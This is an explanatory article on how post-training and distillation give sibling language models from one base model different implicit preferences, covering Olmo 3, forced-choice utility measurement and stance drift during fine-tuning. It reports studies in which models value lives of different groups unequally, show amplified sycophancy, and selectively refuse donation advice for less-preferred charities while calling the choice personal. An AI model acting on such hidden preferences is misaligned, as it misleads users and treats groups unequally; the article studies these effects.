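# Why models that share a base model end up with different implicit preferences, and what distillation from reasoning traces does to them

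## Base models, post-training and models that share a base

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or reason through problems, which is called post-training. Developers can post-train one base model in different ways to produce many different finished models. These models, called siblings, share an architecture and most of what they know, but they can favour different brands, tasks or political positions. Developers often create these differences unintentionally. An implicit preference is a stable tendency of this kind that shows in a model's choices but isn't in its instructions.

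In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked twenty models to choose between an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and gave them two similar choices. The models included Olmo-3-7B-Think and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model with seven billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The gamble has the higher expected payoff (4,000), and Think's choices followed expected payoff closely. Instruct behaved like the conversational models in the study, whose choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described winning or losing. The two models can therefore give opposite answers to the same question when such a change switches Instruct's choice but not Think's. Neither is likely to have seen that question in training, because Ge and colleagues wrote their gambles to resemble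 well-known ones from behavioural economics without copying them.

The difference between Think and Instruct may well be partly one of arithmetic rather than taste, since Think works out the expected payoff and Instruct does not. But models that share a base also differ where there is nothing to calculate. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans give different majority answers and trained eleven versions of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, varying only the share of Democratic answers in the data. Among the answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across the eleven versions. This is unsurprising, because the models had trained on reworded versions of the same questions. More surprisingly, the lean carried over, though more weakly,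 to survey questions that the training data had not covered, and it did so across several base models and training methods.

### What pretraining produces

In pretraining, a model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure does not test whether the text is true or whether anyone ought to agree with it.

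Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a good textbook contains wrong answers on purpose, with an explanation of the mistake. A base model predicts text rather than trying to answer correctly, so when it continues the words "Question" and "Answer" with a wrong option, it may be predicting the textbook perfectly well. Their argument concerns reasoning, but it also applies to preferences. If a base model completes a sentence in favour of one candidate, it has estimated what the writer of such a sentence would probably put next, and a different opening would have implied a different writer.

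A base model is therefore better seen as a source of many possible speakers than as one speaker with opinions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this variety to pretraining text, which comes from millions of authors whose values conflict. There is also some experimental support. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, had models choose between two outcomes and improved one of them step by step. A consistent chooser should never pick the improved version less often than the original. According to the MINT laboratory's slides on the same work, the base version of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, met this standard in 10.1 per cent of cases. The post-trained version met it in 70.7 or 79.5 per cent, depending on the setting.

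The contrast is weaker support for the many-speakers view than MINT takes it to be, because a base model that has not yet learned to answer a two-way question would also score badly, whatever speakers it contained. Liu and colleagues begin each of their training sequences with supervised fine-tuning because the model must first learn to put an option number where the answer goes.

Some tendencies are present before post-training starts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ranks suggestions (a professor's view, the user's own, a stranger's flagged as unreliable) by how much they sway a model's answers to exam questions. The ranking is much the same in base models as in the models post-trained from them. Post-training mostly widened the gaps in influence, several-fold for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but hardly at all for Llama 3.1.

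Post-training also doesn't always leave a model with a single set of preferences. Chawla and colleagues asked an Olmo 3 7B model which person in each of many pairs a runaway car should sacrifice. A mixture of about 2.4 rankings fitted its choices better than any one ranking did, and the figure for human respondents was 2.6. But the same model's answers about which American city has more people required 4.9 rankings, which can hardly reflect competing values because the question is factual. Some of the apparent plurality must therefore be inconsistency in what the model has learned.

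### What each kind of post-training does

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses pairs of a prompt and a response that someone, or some other model, has already written. Training continues as in pretraining, with the same prediction of the next token, except that only the response counts. For a prompt $x$ and a response of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss that training reduces is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

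where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns. If the model gives a target token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 99 per cent it adds 0.01. So what SFT rewards is likeness to the given text, in everything from its conclusion to its turns of phrase. Special markers set the user's turn apart from the assistant's, and Chan and colleagues stress what these do: the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful reply, so the marker comes to call up one kind of speaker out of the many. Every example nudges weights that serve other topics as well, because no part of the network belongs to a single subject.

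**Preference optimisation** trains a model on prompts that each have two responses and a judgement of which is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. An older method trains a separate reward model on the judgements, uses it to score responses that the language model writes, and updates the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both methods train the model towards whatever features distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones, which may include features the judge did not consider.

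**Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR)** needs prompts and a way to check answers, but no model responses. The model writes several rollouts (complete responses) to one prompt, and a program checks each against the known solution or runs the code. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm, each rollout earns credit relative to its group. In the version that Olmo 3 uses, the credit, or advantage, of rollout $i$ is

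$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G),$$

with $r_i$ the reward and $G$ the number of rollouts. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.375, so training makes the tokens of each correct rollout more probable with a strength of 0.625 and those of each wrong one less probable with a strength of 0.375. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. The text comes from the model itself, so RLVR shifts weight among things that the model already sometimes writes. SFT can force on it things that it would never have written.

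**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Originally, the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. For present reasoning models, the most important form is trace distillation, which is ordinary SFT on the teacher's reasoning traces (the step-by-step text before an answer) and answers. It uses the same loss as above, and the only difference is that the teacher wrote the data. DeepSeek made its small distilled versions of R1 this way.

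Any of these methods can update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the addition is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Olmo 3 from base to Think and Instruct

Most companies publish a finished model and say little about the data behind it. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI also released the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process. *Represented but misread* (2026) is one of several studies that use these checkpoints to trace a change in the model through the stages of training.

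The 7B base model was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, then 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. The second portion deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. Its training therefore already included assistant-style text before post-training began, so the distinction between a base model and an assistant is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

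The developers post-trained the base model in three ways. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. RL-Zero is a set of research models trained with reinforcement learning from the base, without SFT. The table shows the two main lines at the 7B scale, using figures from Ettinger and colleagues.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Olmo 3 base | Think's SFT checkpoint |
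| SFT | 2.27 million examples with reasoning traces, largely by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | 2.15 million examples without traces, many by OpenAI's GPT models |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs: Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's | 260,000 pairs: the same contrast with reasoning off, plus GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs |
| RLVR | 105,000 prompts | 172,000 prompts |

Other companies' models wrote much of what Think learned to imitate. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, supplied most of the mathematics and a large part of the code. DeepSeek R1 answered the prompts for ordinary chat, safety, non-English languages and work with tables. These roughly 283,000 examples are only about one in eight, but they are where a teacher model's tastes and values can show most. Aware of this risk, the developers filtered out examples that mentioned other model developers, had too many Chinese characters or reflected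 Chinese political values in the reasoning.

In the DPO stage for Think, Ettinger and colleagues assumed that a response from the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 was better than one from the 0.6-billion-weight version, and trained on the contrast without anyone judging the pairs. Further SFT on the larger model's responses lowered the average benchmark score of a development checkpoint from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with the same responses as the preferred ones raised it to 72.9. But this method trains on every difference between a large Qwen model's responses and a tiny one's, and those differences may include more than competence.

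The label "verifiable" is also not entirely accurate for the last stage. About a fifth of Think's prompts in that stage are general chat, and another language model, Qwen3 32B by default, scores the responses between 0 and 1, in some cases without a reference answer. The reward for these prompts therefore depends partly on the judge model's preferences. The developers also dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training can change the weights more freely.

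Instruct's SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, because this warm start raised the average score of a trial version from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct therefore trained on the traces of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 first, and then on 2.15 million examples in another style. Since Think and Instruct share that first SFT stage as well as a base, the base is only one possible source of anything they agree on.

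### Stage, route and data

For any difference between models that share a base, we can ask which training stage created it, how, and whether anyone can trace it to particular training data.

Early evidence suggests that the models diverge at SFT. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two Olmo 3 SFT checkpoints, before any DPO or RLVR, and finds self-correction in 34.5 per cent of Think's responses and 1.0 per cent of Instruct's. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT, while Instruct lost 38 per cent. Instruct then lost another 23 points at DPO and Think only 4, so the two finished at nearly the same low level. RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity.

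Ge and colleagues also suspect SFT in the case of the gambles, since they saw no systematic effect of the later stages, but their own figures give some reason for doubt. They estimated each checkpoint's decisiveness on a scale from near 0 (choosing at random) to a cap of 1,000. When the prompt showed past payoffs instead of stated odds, Think's decisiveness over gains was about 22 after SFT and 1,000 after DPO. Such estimates can be unstable, as the researchers warn, but a jump of that size is hard to reconcile with SFT being the only cause.

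Released checkpoints cannot show which training stage caused a preference, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Controlled experiments can better isolate these effects. *Value Drifts* (2025) separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the dataset. Liu and colleagues train the same base models with five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO while controlling the mix of opinions in the training data, and they find that even the order of DPO and GRPO matters.

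How models acquire these preferences is more puzzling. Some training data state a position, and the model learns to repeat it. Olmo 3's choices between gambles don't seem to have been learned this way. Neither do the political and social leanings in another result from Liu and colleagues, where students acquired them from a teacher through training data with no explicit opinion questions. Possible sources include examples on other subjects, a judge's habits, and traits of a teacher that remain in its prose after filtering.

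Olmo 3 is about as favourable a case as exists for tracing a difference between models to their training data, since anyone can search the examples. But Ettinger and colleagues made the final Think SFT model by merging two checkpoints trained with different learning rates, and they chose among candidates partly by asking them informal "vibe-test" questions. A complete list of the training examples would not include those choices.

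## How a model's implicit preferences are measured

Researchers measure a model's implicit preferences with the forced-choice method, which economists also use with people. They offer the model two options at a time and work out a ranking from many such choices. Asking a model what it values is not much help, because its answers may show no preference between people from two countries even if it consistently favours one country's people when it has to choose.

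### From choices to scores

The method has four steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show the model two of them and ask which it prefers.
3. Repeat the question several times in each order, so that each outcome comes first in half of the trials.
4. Fit a score, or utility, to each outcome, so that the scores together predict the choices as well as possible.

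The simplest way to do the last step is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same mathematics as chess ratings. If outcomes $A$ and $B$ have utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, the probability of choosing $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

The share of the time that a model chooses $A$ over $B$, $P$, depends only on the gap between their utilities, which is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent. If one sibling chooses $A$ 70 per cent of the time and another chooses it 30 per cent of the time, their gaps are $\ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85$ and $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$. On the Elo scale used in chess, $A$ is 147 points ahead of $B$ for the first sibling and 147 points behind for the second.

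With more outcomes, the scores also predict the model's choices on pairs it never saw. If $A$ scores 0.85 higher than $B$, and $B$ scores 0.85 higher than $C$, the model should choose $A$ over $C$ about 84 per cent of the time. If it chooses $A$ only half the time, no set of scores will fit its choices well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices are coherent, meaning that they follow a single underlying order.

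The Thurstonian model is a variant in which each outcome's utility is itself random, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This allows for a model that is steady about some outcomes and erratic about others. The units differ from Bradley-Terry units: if the two variances add up to 1, a 70 per cent share means a gap of 0.52 rather than 0.85.

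In either version, the size of a gap depends on how random the model's answers are as well as how much it favours one option. For example, when the answer is a single token, halving the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, doubles every Bradley-Terry gap and raises a 70 per cent share to 84 per cent. Post-training can have a similar effect, because it narrows the range of answers more in some siblings than in others. Two siblings could therefore rank every outcome in the same order and still show very different gaps.

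Asking in both orders matters because many models favour one position. A model with no preference between $A$ and $B$ might still pick whichever comes first 80 per cent of the time. If $A$ always came first, the model would appear to favour it by 1.39, which is more than the first sibling's real preference. Over both orders its share for $A$ is 50 per cent, and the false preference disappears. But averaging can also hide the effect of order. A model that chooses $A$ 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second averages 70 per cent, the same as a sibling that chooses $A$ 70 per cent of the time in either order.

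### Utility Engineering and exchange rates

Much of the current work on models' preferences builds on *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They then fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm that concentrates on pairs with close scores or few comparisons so far. This reduced the number to about 9,000 pairs, with ten answers for each pair in each order.

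The main finding was that coherence rises with scale. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, chose more decisively and had fewer cyclic preferences ($x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted 92 per cent of the rest, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random.

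Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their results show that the choices aren't random, but are weaker evidence that the values are the model's own. A larger model also predicts more accurately how people usually rank a cured disease and a coffee mug, and it could produce a coherent ranking from those predictions alone.

The researchers also found that larger models had similar utilities, even across developers, and suggest that this is because their pretraining data overlapped. If they are right, siblings should agree about most outcomes, and post-training would explain their remaining differences. But all the models were chat models, and their post-training probably overlapped too, so the similarity could have come from either stage. The researchers made a sibling themselves by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes of a simulated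 citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent, so a fairly small amount of SFT can change measured preferences a great deal.

The study is best known for its "exchange rates" between human lives. Here each outcome includes a quantity, such as a number of people from some country whom a treatment saves from terminal illness. For each group $X$, the researchers fit a curve to the utilities of different numbers $N$:

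$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

They then find the numbers of lives at which two groups have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope $a$, one life from group $X$ is worth $e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$ lives from group $Y$. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

GPT-4o never had to make that trade. The figure is calculated from two fitted curves, and the exponential makes it very sensitive to their slope. If $b_X$ and $b_Y$ differ by 1.15, a slope of 0.5 gives an exchange rate of 10 to 1, but a slope of 0.25 gives 100 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the numbers will therefore show extreme exchange rates even if it only mildly favours one group.

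A rerun of the method in October 2025 covered newer models and added groups defined by race, sex and immigration status. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 valued most racial groups about equally but valued white lives far less, and GPT-5 valued them at about a twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued every group differently, while Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost equally across race and sex. The developer's country didn't predict much. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was almost indistinguishable from GPT-5 on race, while GPT-5 Mini, also from OpenAI, differed from GPT-5 in several categories.

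In the rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among groups defined by immigration status and "illegal aliens" second from last. Since the two phrases describe the same people, the method must have measured, at least in part, the tone of the words. This is a reason to be cautious about the rerun's other results.

Ranking named people, companies and countries avoids both the fitted curves and the arithmetic on lives. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where several of the Utility Engineering researchers work, does this in its *AI Values Dashboard*. The dashboard covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and gives Bradley-Terry scores on the Elo scale. The Center asks more than one question about each pair. For people, it asks whom the model would work for, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts to do the right thing and whom it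 cares about more. Each question has its own ranking, so readers can check whether a model's favourites stay the same when the wording changes.

The dashboard's settings suit a broad survey better than a close comparison. Each model gives a brief reason before it chooses, with its thinking mode switched off. It sees each pair only once in each order, so the result for any one pair is unreliable and the ranking depends on combining thousands of pairs. The four models also come from four developers, so a difference between their rankings could come from pretraining as easily as from post-training.

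### Objections to the method

The first objection is that the question is ambiguous. *Utility Engineering* gives the model two observations about the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model might choose the more welcome piece of news rather than the person it would save. For example, news that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is simply good news, because the disease is common there. The same news from the United States also implies that someone caught malaria there, which might mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

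Rewording the prompt changes the results considerably. If each option also states that the people in the other option die, GPT-4o's rate falls from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The Utility Engineering researchers reply that terminal illness exists everywhere, so a case of it doesn't imply anything unusual about a country, and that the reworded options describe different states of the world, which needn't have the same utilities. The first point answers the malaria example, but neither explains why a more explicit choice should remove most of the gap. The researchers also accept that a model has no single utility function, and report that the rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering.

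The order of the groups stayed the same after the rewording, with GPT-4o still valuing Nigerian lives above Japanese ones and Japanese lives above American ones. Rankings therefore seem to be more stable than ratios, and a claim that two models that share a base model rank outcomes differently is safer than a claim that one of them values something ten times as much.

Order effects also raise the question of whether a model that keeps choosing the first option has any preference at all. The researchers argue that a model expresses indifference this way when it has to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answers "A" regardless of which option is labeled A. In both orders, it takes the money if the sum is raised to $10,000 and the car if the sum is lowered to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also improved predictions of choices left out of the fit, as one would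 expect if the position-bound answers came from near ties. This explains close choices well, and it means that averaging discards less information about preferences than it might seem to.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary from one short period to another. In repeated requests through OpenAI's interface, GPT-4o-mini chose between receiving $30 and saving a stranger's life. In some short periods it took the money about 60 per cent of the time, and in others it saved the life about 90 per cent of the time, with no change to the prompt. When the researchers tried the same prompt, the model saved the life in more than 95 per cent of cases. Nobody has established the cause, so twenty answers collected within a minute may amount to fewer than twenty independent observations.

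The reply format also affects the scores. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among twelve tasks, from inventing a deep-sea creature to sabotaging nuclear power stations, once in free text and once in a fixed format that required a choice. With "do nothing" set at zero, each task's score had the same sign in both formats, but the sizes of the scores changed, for some tasks by more than the margin of error. This was partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text.

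Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were highly correlated across all these versions. But every version still required a choice between two short labels. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would still be perfect if a new format halved every utility. These checks therefore support the rankings but provide little evidence about the magnitudes, which the critics dispute.

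Another objection concerns monotonicity, the requirement that more of a good thing should never score lower than less of it. The fitted utilities sometimes break it, for instance by scoring $600,000 above $800,000. This is probably an estimation error, since the algorithm compares only a fraction of the pairs, and a model that sees the two sums side by side will usually take the larger. When the researchers tested every pair, the sums mostly fell into the right order. A misplaced sum can still distort the scores of whatever the algorithm compared it with. Estimation error also doesn't explain every failure, since Ajayi and colleagues found some in models' direct choices.

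Some experiments test more than whether a model ranks outcomes consistently. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends an earlier experiment in which models chose moves in a game while the prompt attached pain or pleasure of varying intensity to some of them. A model with a real preference should change its moves as the intensity rises. Some models adapted to the intensity and some switched at a threshold, but others made weak trade-offs or none. Overall, coherent preferences were rare. This result is compatible with the high coherence in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank 500 outcomes in a stable order and still fail to weigh one of them against a competing goal.

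### Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

A ranking matters to users only if it affects what the model does for them. Mazeika and colleagues made a first attempt to test this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that preferences carry over from two-way choices to free answers, but both are answers to hypothetical questions, which a model can distinguish from real situations.

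Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a more thorough test in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and separately ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers then examined how the models behaved in new conversations that never mentioned the earlier questions.

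| Behaviour | Relation to the model's own preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for an entity | Higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
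| Success at research and hacking tasks that earn money for an entity | No significant relation in any model |

The donation advice is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest, because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Refusals are better evidence, because nothing in the request invited the model to express a preference by declining. The reasons given for refusing also varied with preference. Three of the models described the decision as personal in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals about their most-preferred entities, but in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals about their least-preferred. A user who saw one polite refusal could not tell that the model would have answered about another charity.

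A model's preferences had a tiny effect or none on the quality of its work. The model whose accuracy was most strongly related to its preferences answered 88.9 per cent of the reading questions correctly for its least-favoured entity and 89.5 per cent for its favourite, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. For the research and hacking tasks, Slama and colleagues used only the five most and five least preferred entities, and they warn that they could have missed a small effect.

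There may also be a simpler reason for the lack of effect. Recent models don't do better on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding when a prompt urges them to make their best effort, so they may already be trying as hard as they can, whatever their preferences. However, a panel of three judge models found that seven recent models wrote noticeably better when the prompt told them to try harder. The writing tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese.

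The same seven models then wrote for a competition whose prize would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of their own rankings. No model wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred on any of the four tasks. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and even a prize that would save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. The models did write worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, such as a bioweapon, so they had processed what the prize was for. When the prompt urged effort, 88 per cent of 59 measured text features moved in the direction that judges liked. When the prize would bring about a preferred outcome, 52.5 per cent did, which is about what chance would give.

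Forced choices can predict what a model will recommend and when it will refuse, but they are a poor guide to how hard it will work. They are still worth comparing between two models that share a base model. If one recommends a brand or a charity more often than the other, users will get different advice, whether or not either model has anything like a desire.

### What a fair comparison of siblings needs

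The siblings should get the same prompts in the same chat template (the turn markers and any default instructions). A default instruction to be concise, for example, could change one sibling's answers but not the other's. Using the same template can be difficult because developers often train siblings on different ones, and a model may behave oddly in a template it wasn't trained on. In that case, it makes sense to run every sibling in both templates and check whether the difference between siblings remains. Temperature, reply format and the use of reasoning before the answer should also match.

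Researchers need to present each pair of options in both orders and report the results separately, because two models with the same base and the same average can differ in how much the order affects their choices. They also need to repeat each question enough times. A model that picks one option 70 per cent of the time in the long run could easily pick it in 50 or 90 per cent of a sample of twenty answers. Sampling with several random seeds reduces this error, but doesn't show whether the difference between the models would appear again if developers repeated the training. Testing that requires training each version several times with different seeds, which is affordable for small experimental models but usually too expensive for commercial ones.

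Researchers also have to check that each model is engaging with the question. Slama and colleagues asked their models to put the same entities in alphabetical order. The models did so almost perfectly, which shows that they could follow the instruction. The alphabetical order bore no relation to their preferences, so they weren't simply listing names alphabetically when asked to choose. A choice between a larger and a smaller sum of money would serve the same purpose. Researchers also need to count refusals separately. The Center for AI Safety drops refusals before fitting its scores, which is reasonable if they occur at random, but in the donation experiment they closely followed the models' preferences.

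Checking how much probability a model gives to valid answers matters most for base models, because they may continue the text without answering. Suppose that one sibling gives option $A$ a probability of 70 per cent and option $B$ 30 per cent, while another gives them 7 and 3 per cent and the remaining 90 per cent to other text. A fit that uses only valid answers assigns both siblings the same log-odds gap of 0.85, although the second chooses an option only 10 per cent of the time.

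## How supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances

Most prompts in an SFT dataset are there to teach the model to follow instructions, and ask for things like an email, a summary or an explanation. Few ask for a political opinion. But in every response, the writer also adopts a tone, hedges to some degree, and either accepts or questions the user's assumptions. A writer who lists ten ways to fight climate change has accepted that people should fight it. Since SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole response, the model learns the writer's attitude along with the useful content.

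On a contested question, the first few words often settle the attitude. Take "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A response that opens with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" will usually go on to give arguments on both sides, while one that opens with "I don't think that's a good idea" will usually go on to defend immigration. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training responses to such questions open with the disclaimer, and that the model gives this opening a probability $p$. The average loss from this one choice is

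$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q) \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If 70 per cent of the responses open with the disclaimer, the loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ but 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. So SFT pushes the model towards the mixture of attitudes in the data rather than towards the most common one. The political experiments of Liu and colleagues fit this: models that had trained only on a balanced mix of opinions mostly showed no strong lean to either party.

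### Measuring stances during training

*Value Drifts* (Mehar Bhatia and colleagues, October 2025) measured how the stances of four base models changed during supervised fine-tuning. It used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics on which people disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o wrote the questions by rephrasing prompts from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries.

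At each checkpoint, the model wrote five responses to every question. GPT-4o labelled each response as support, oppose or neutral, where "neutral" covers both balanced answers and refusals to take a side. The labels describe the response's stance on the topic, so answering "no" to closing the gates counts as support for immigration. The model's stance distribution on a topic is the average of GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels across all 250 responses, such as 0.5 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.2 oppose.

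The researchers track this distribution with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's share between the start and end of a training stage:

$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start}),$$

where $v_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on the topic. The three magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, apart from rounding, because one stance can only gain what the others lose. Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that pass before the share comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means that the share got there 9 per cent of the way through. This is only informative when the magnitude is large, because a share that hardly moves is always close to its extreme.

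GPT-4o seems fairly reliable as a judge. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with its labels on 92 per cent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 per cent of 25,000 responses. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 slightly exaggerates majorities. Where a single token decides the stance, it raises a probability of 70 per cent to about 77 per cent.

### One base model, two datasets

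Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model separately on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, updating all the weights over three passes through the data. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models, and its English part supplied 255,751 training examples. Alpaca supplied 46,801 instructions with answers, which text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, generated from 175 human-written examples.

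Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions. The table shows the drift magnitudes on immigration.

| Base model | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.12 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.13 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.22 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
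| Qwen-3-8B | −0.20 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Because both models started from the same base, the gap between them equals the difference between these changes. The WildChat model's neutral share is 37 points higher than the Alpaca model's, its supportive share is 27 points lower, and its opposed share is 11 points lower.

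Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the share of neutral responses on all 11 topics in all four models, by 10 points (race, in Qwen-3-8B) to 76 points (abortion, in Llama-3-8B). Alpaca's effect was less consistent. It hardly changed Qwen-3-4B's support for immigration, and most of the drifts it caused across the four models were below 0.15.

The change under WildChat was also fast relative to the length of the training run. The drift time of the neutral share was 0.09 for every topic and every model. This is the first saved checkpoint, so the change may have happened even earlier. But by that checkpoint, each model had already seen about 64,000 examples (500 steps of 128 examples each), more than Alpaca contains in total.

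The Alpaca version of Llama-3-3B processed about 140,000 examples over its three passes and was still no more neutral on immigration than the base model. The WildChat version had become neutral after fewer than half as many examples. This helps rule out WildChat's larger size as the explanation for the difference between the datasets.

A rise in neutral answers isn't quite the same as a change of preference. Fine-tuning on WildChat reduced Llama-3-3B's opposing answers more than its supporting ones, so the remaining opinions favoured immigration more than before. In Qwen-3-4B, it reduced the supporting answers more, so the remaining opinions shifted towards opposition. The forced-choice tests described in the previous section have no neutral option, so they might detect only these smaller shifts and miss the larger rise in neutral answers. That rise matters more for users who ask open questions,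 because it affects whether they get an opinion at all.

The topic labels may also make some stance scores misleading. For questions about race, GPT-4o judged whether a response supported or opposed "racism", and training on Alpaca increased Llama-3-3B's measured support by 0.13. This increase probably arose because GPT-4o counted some anti-racist answers as support for the topic. High agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini doesn't rule out this error, since both models could have interpreted the label the same way.

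### Whose habits the model learns

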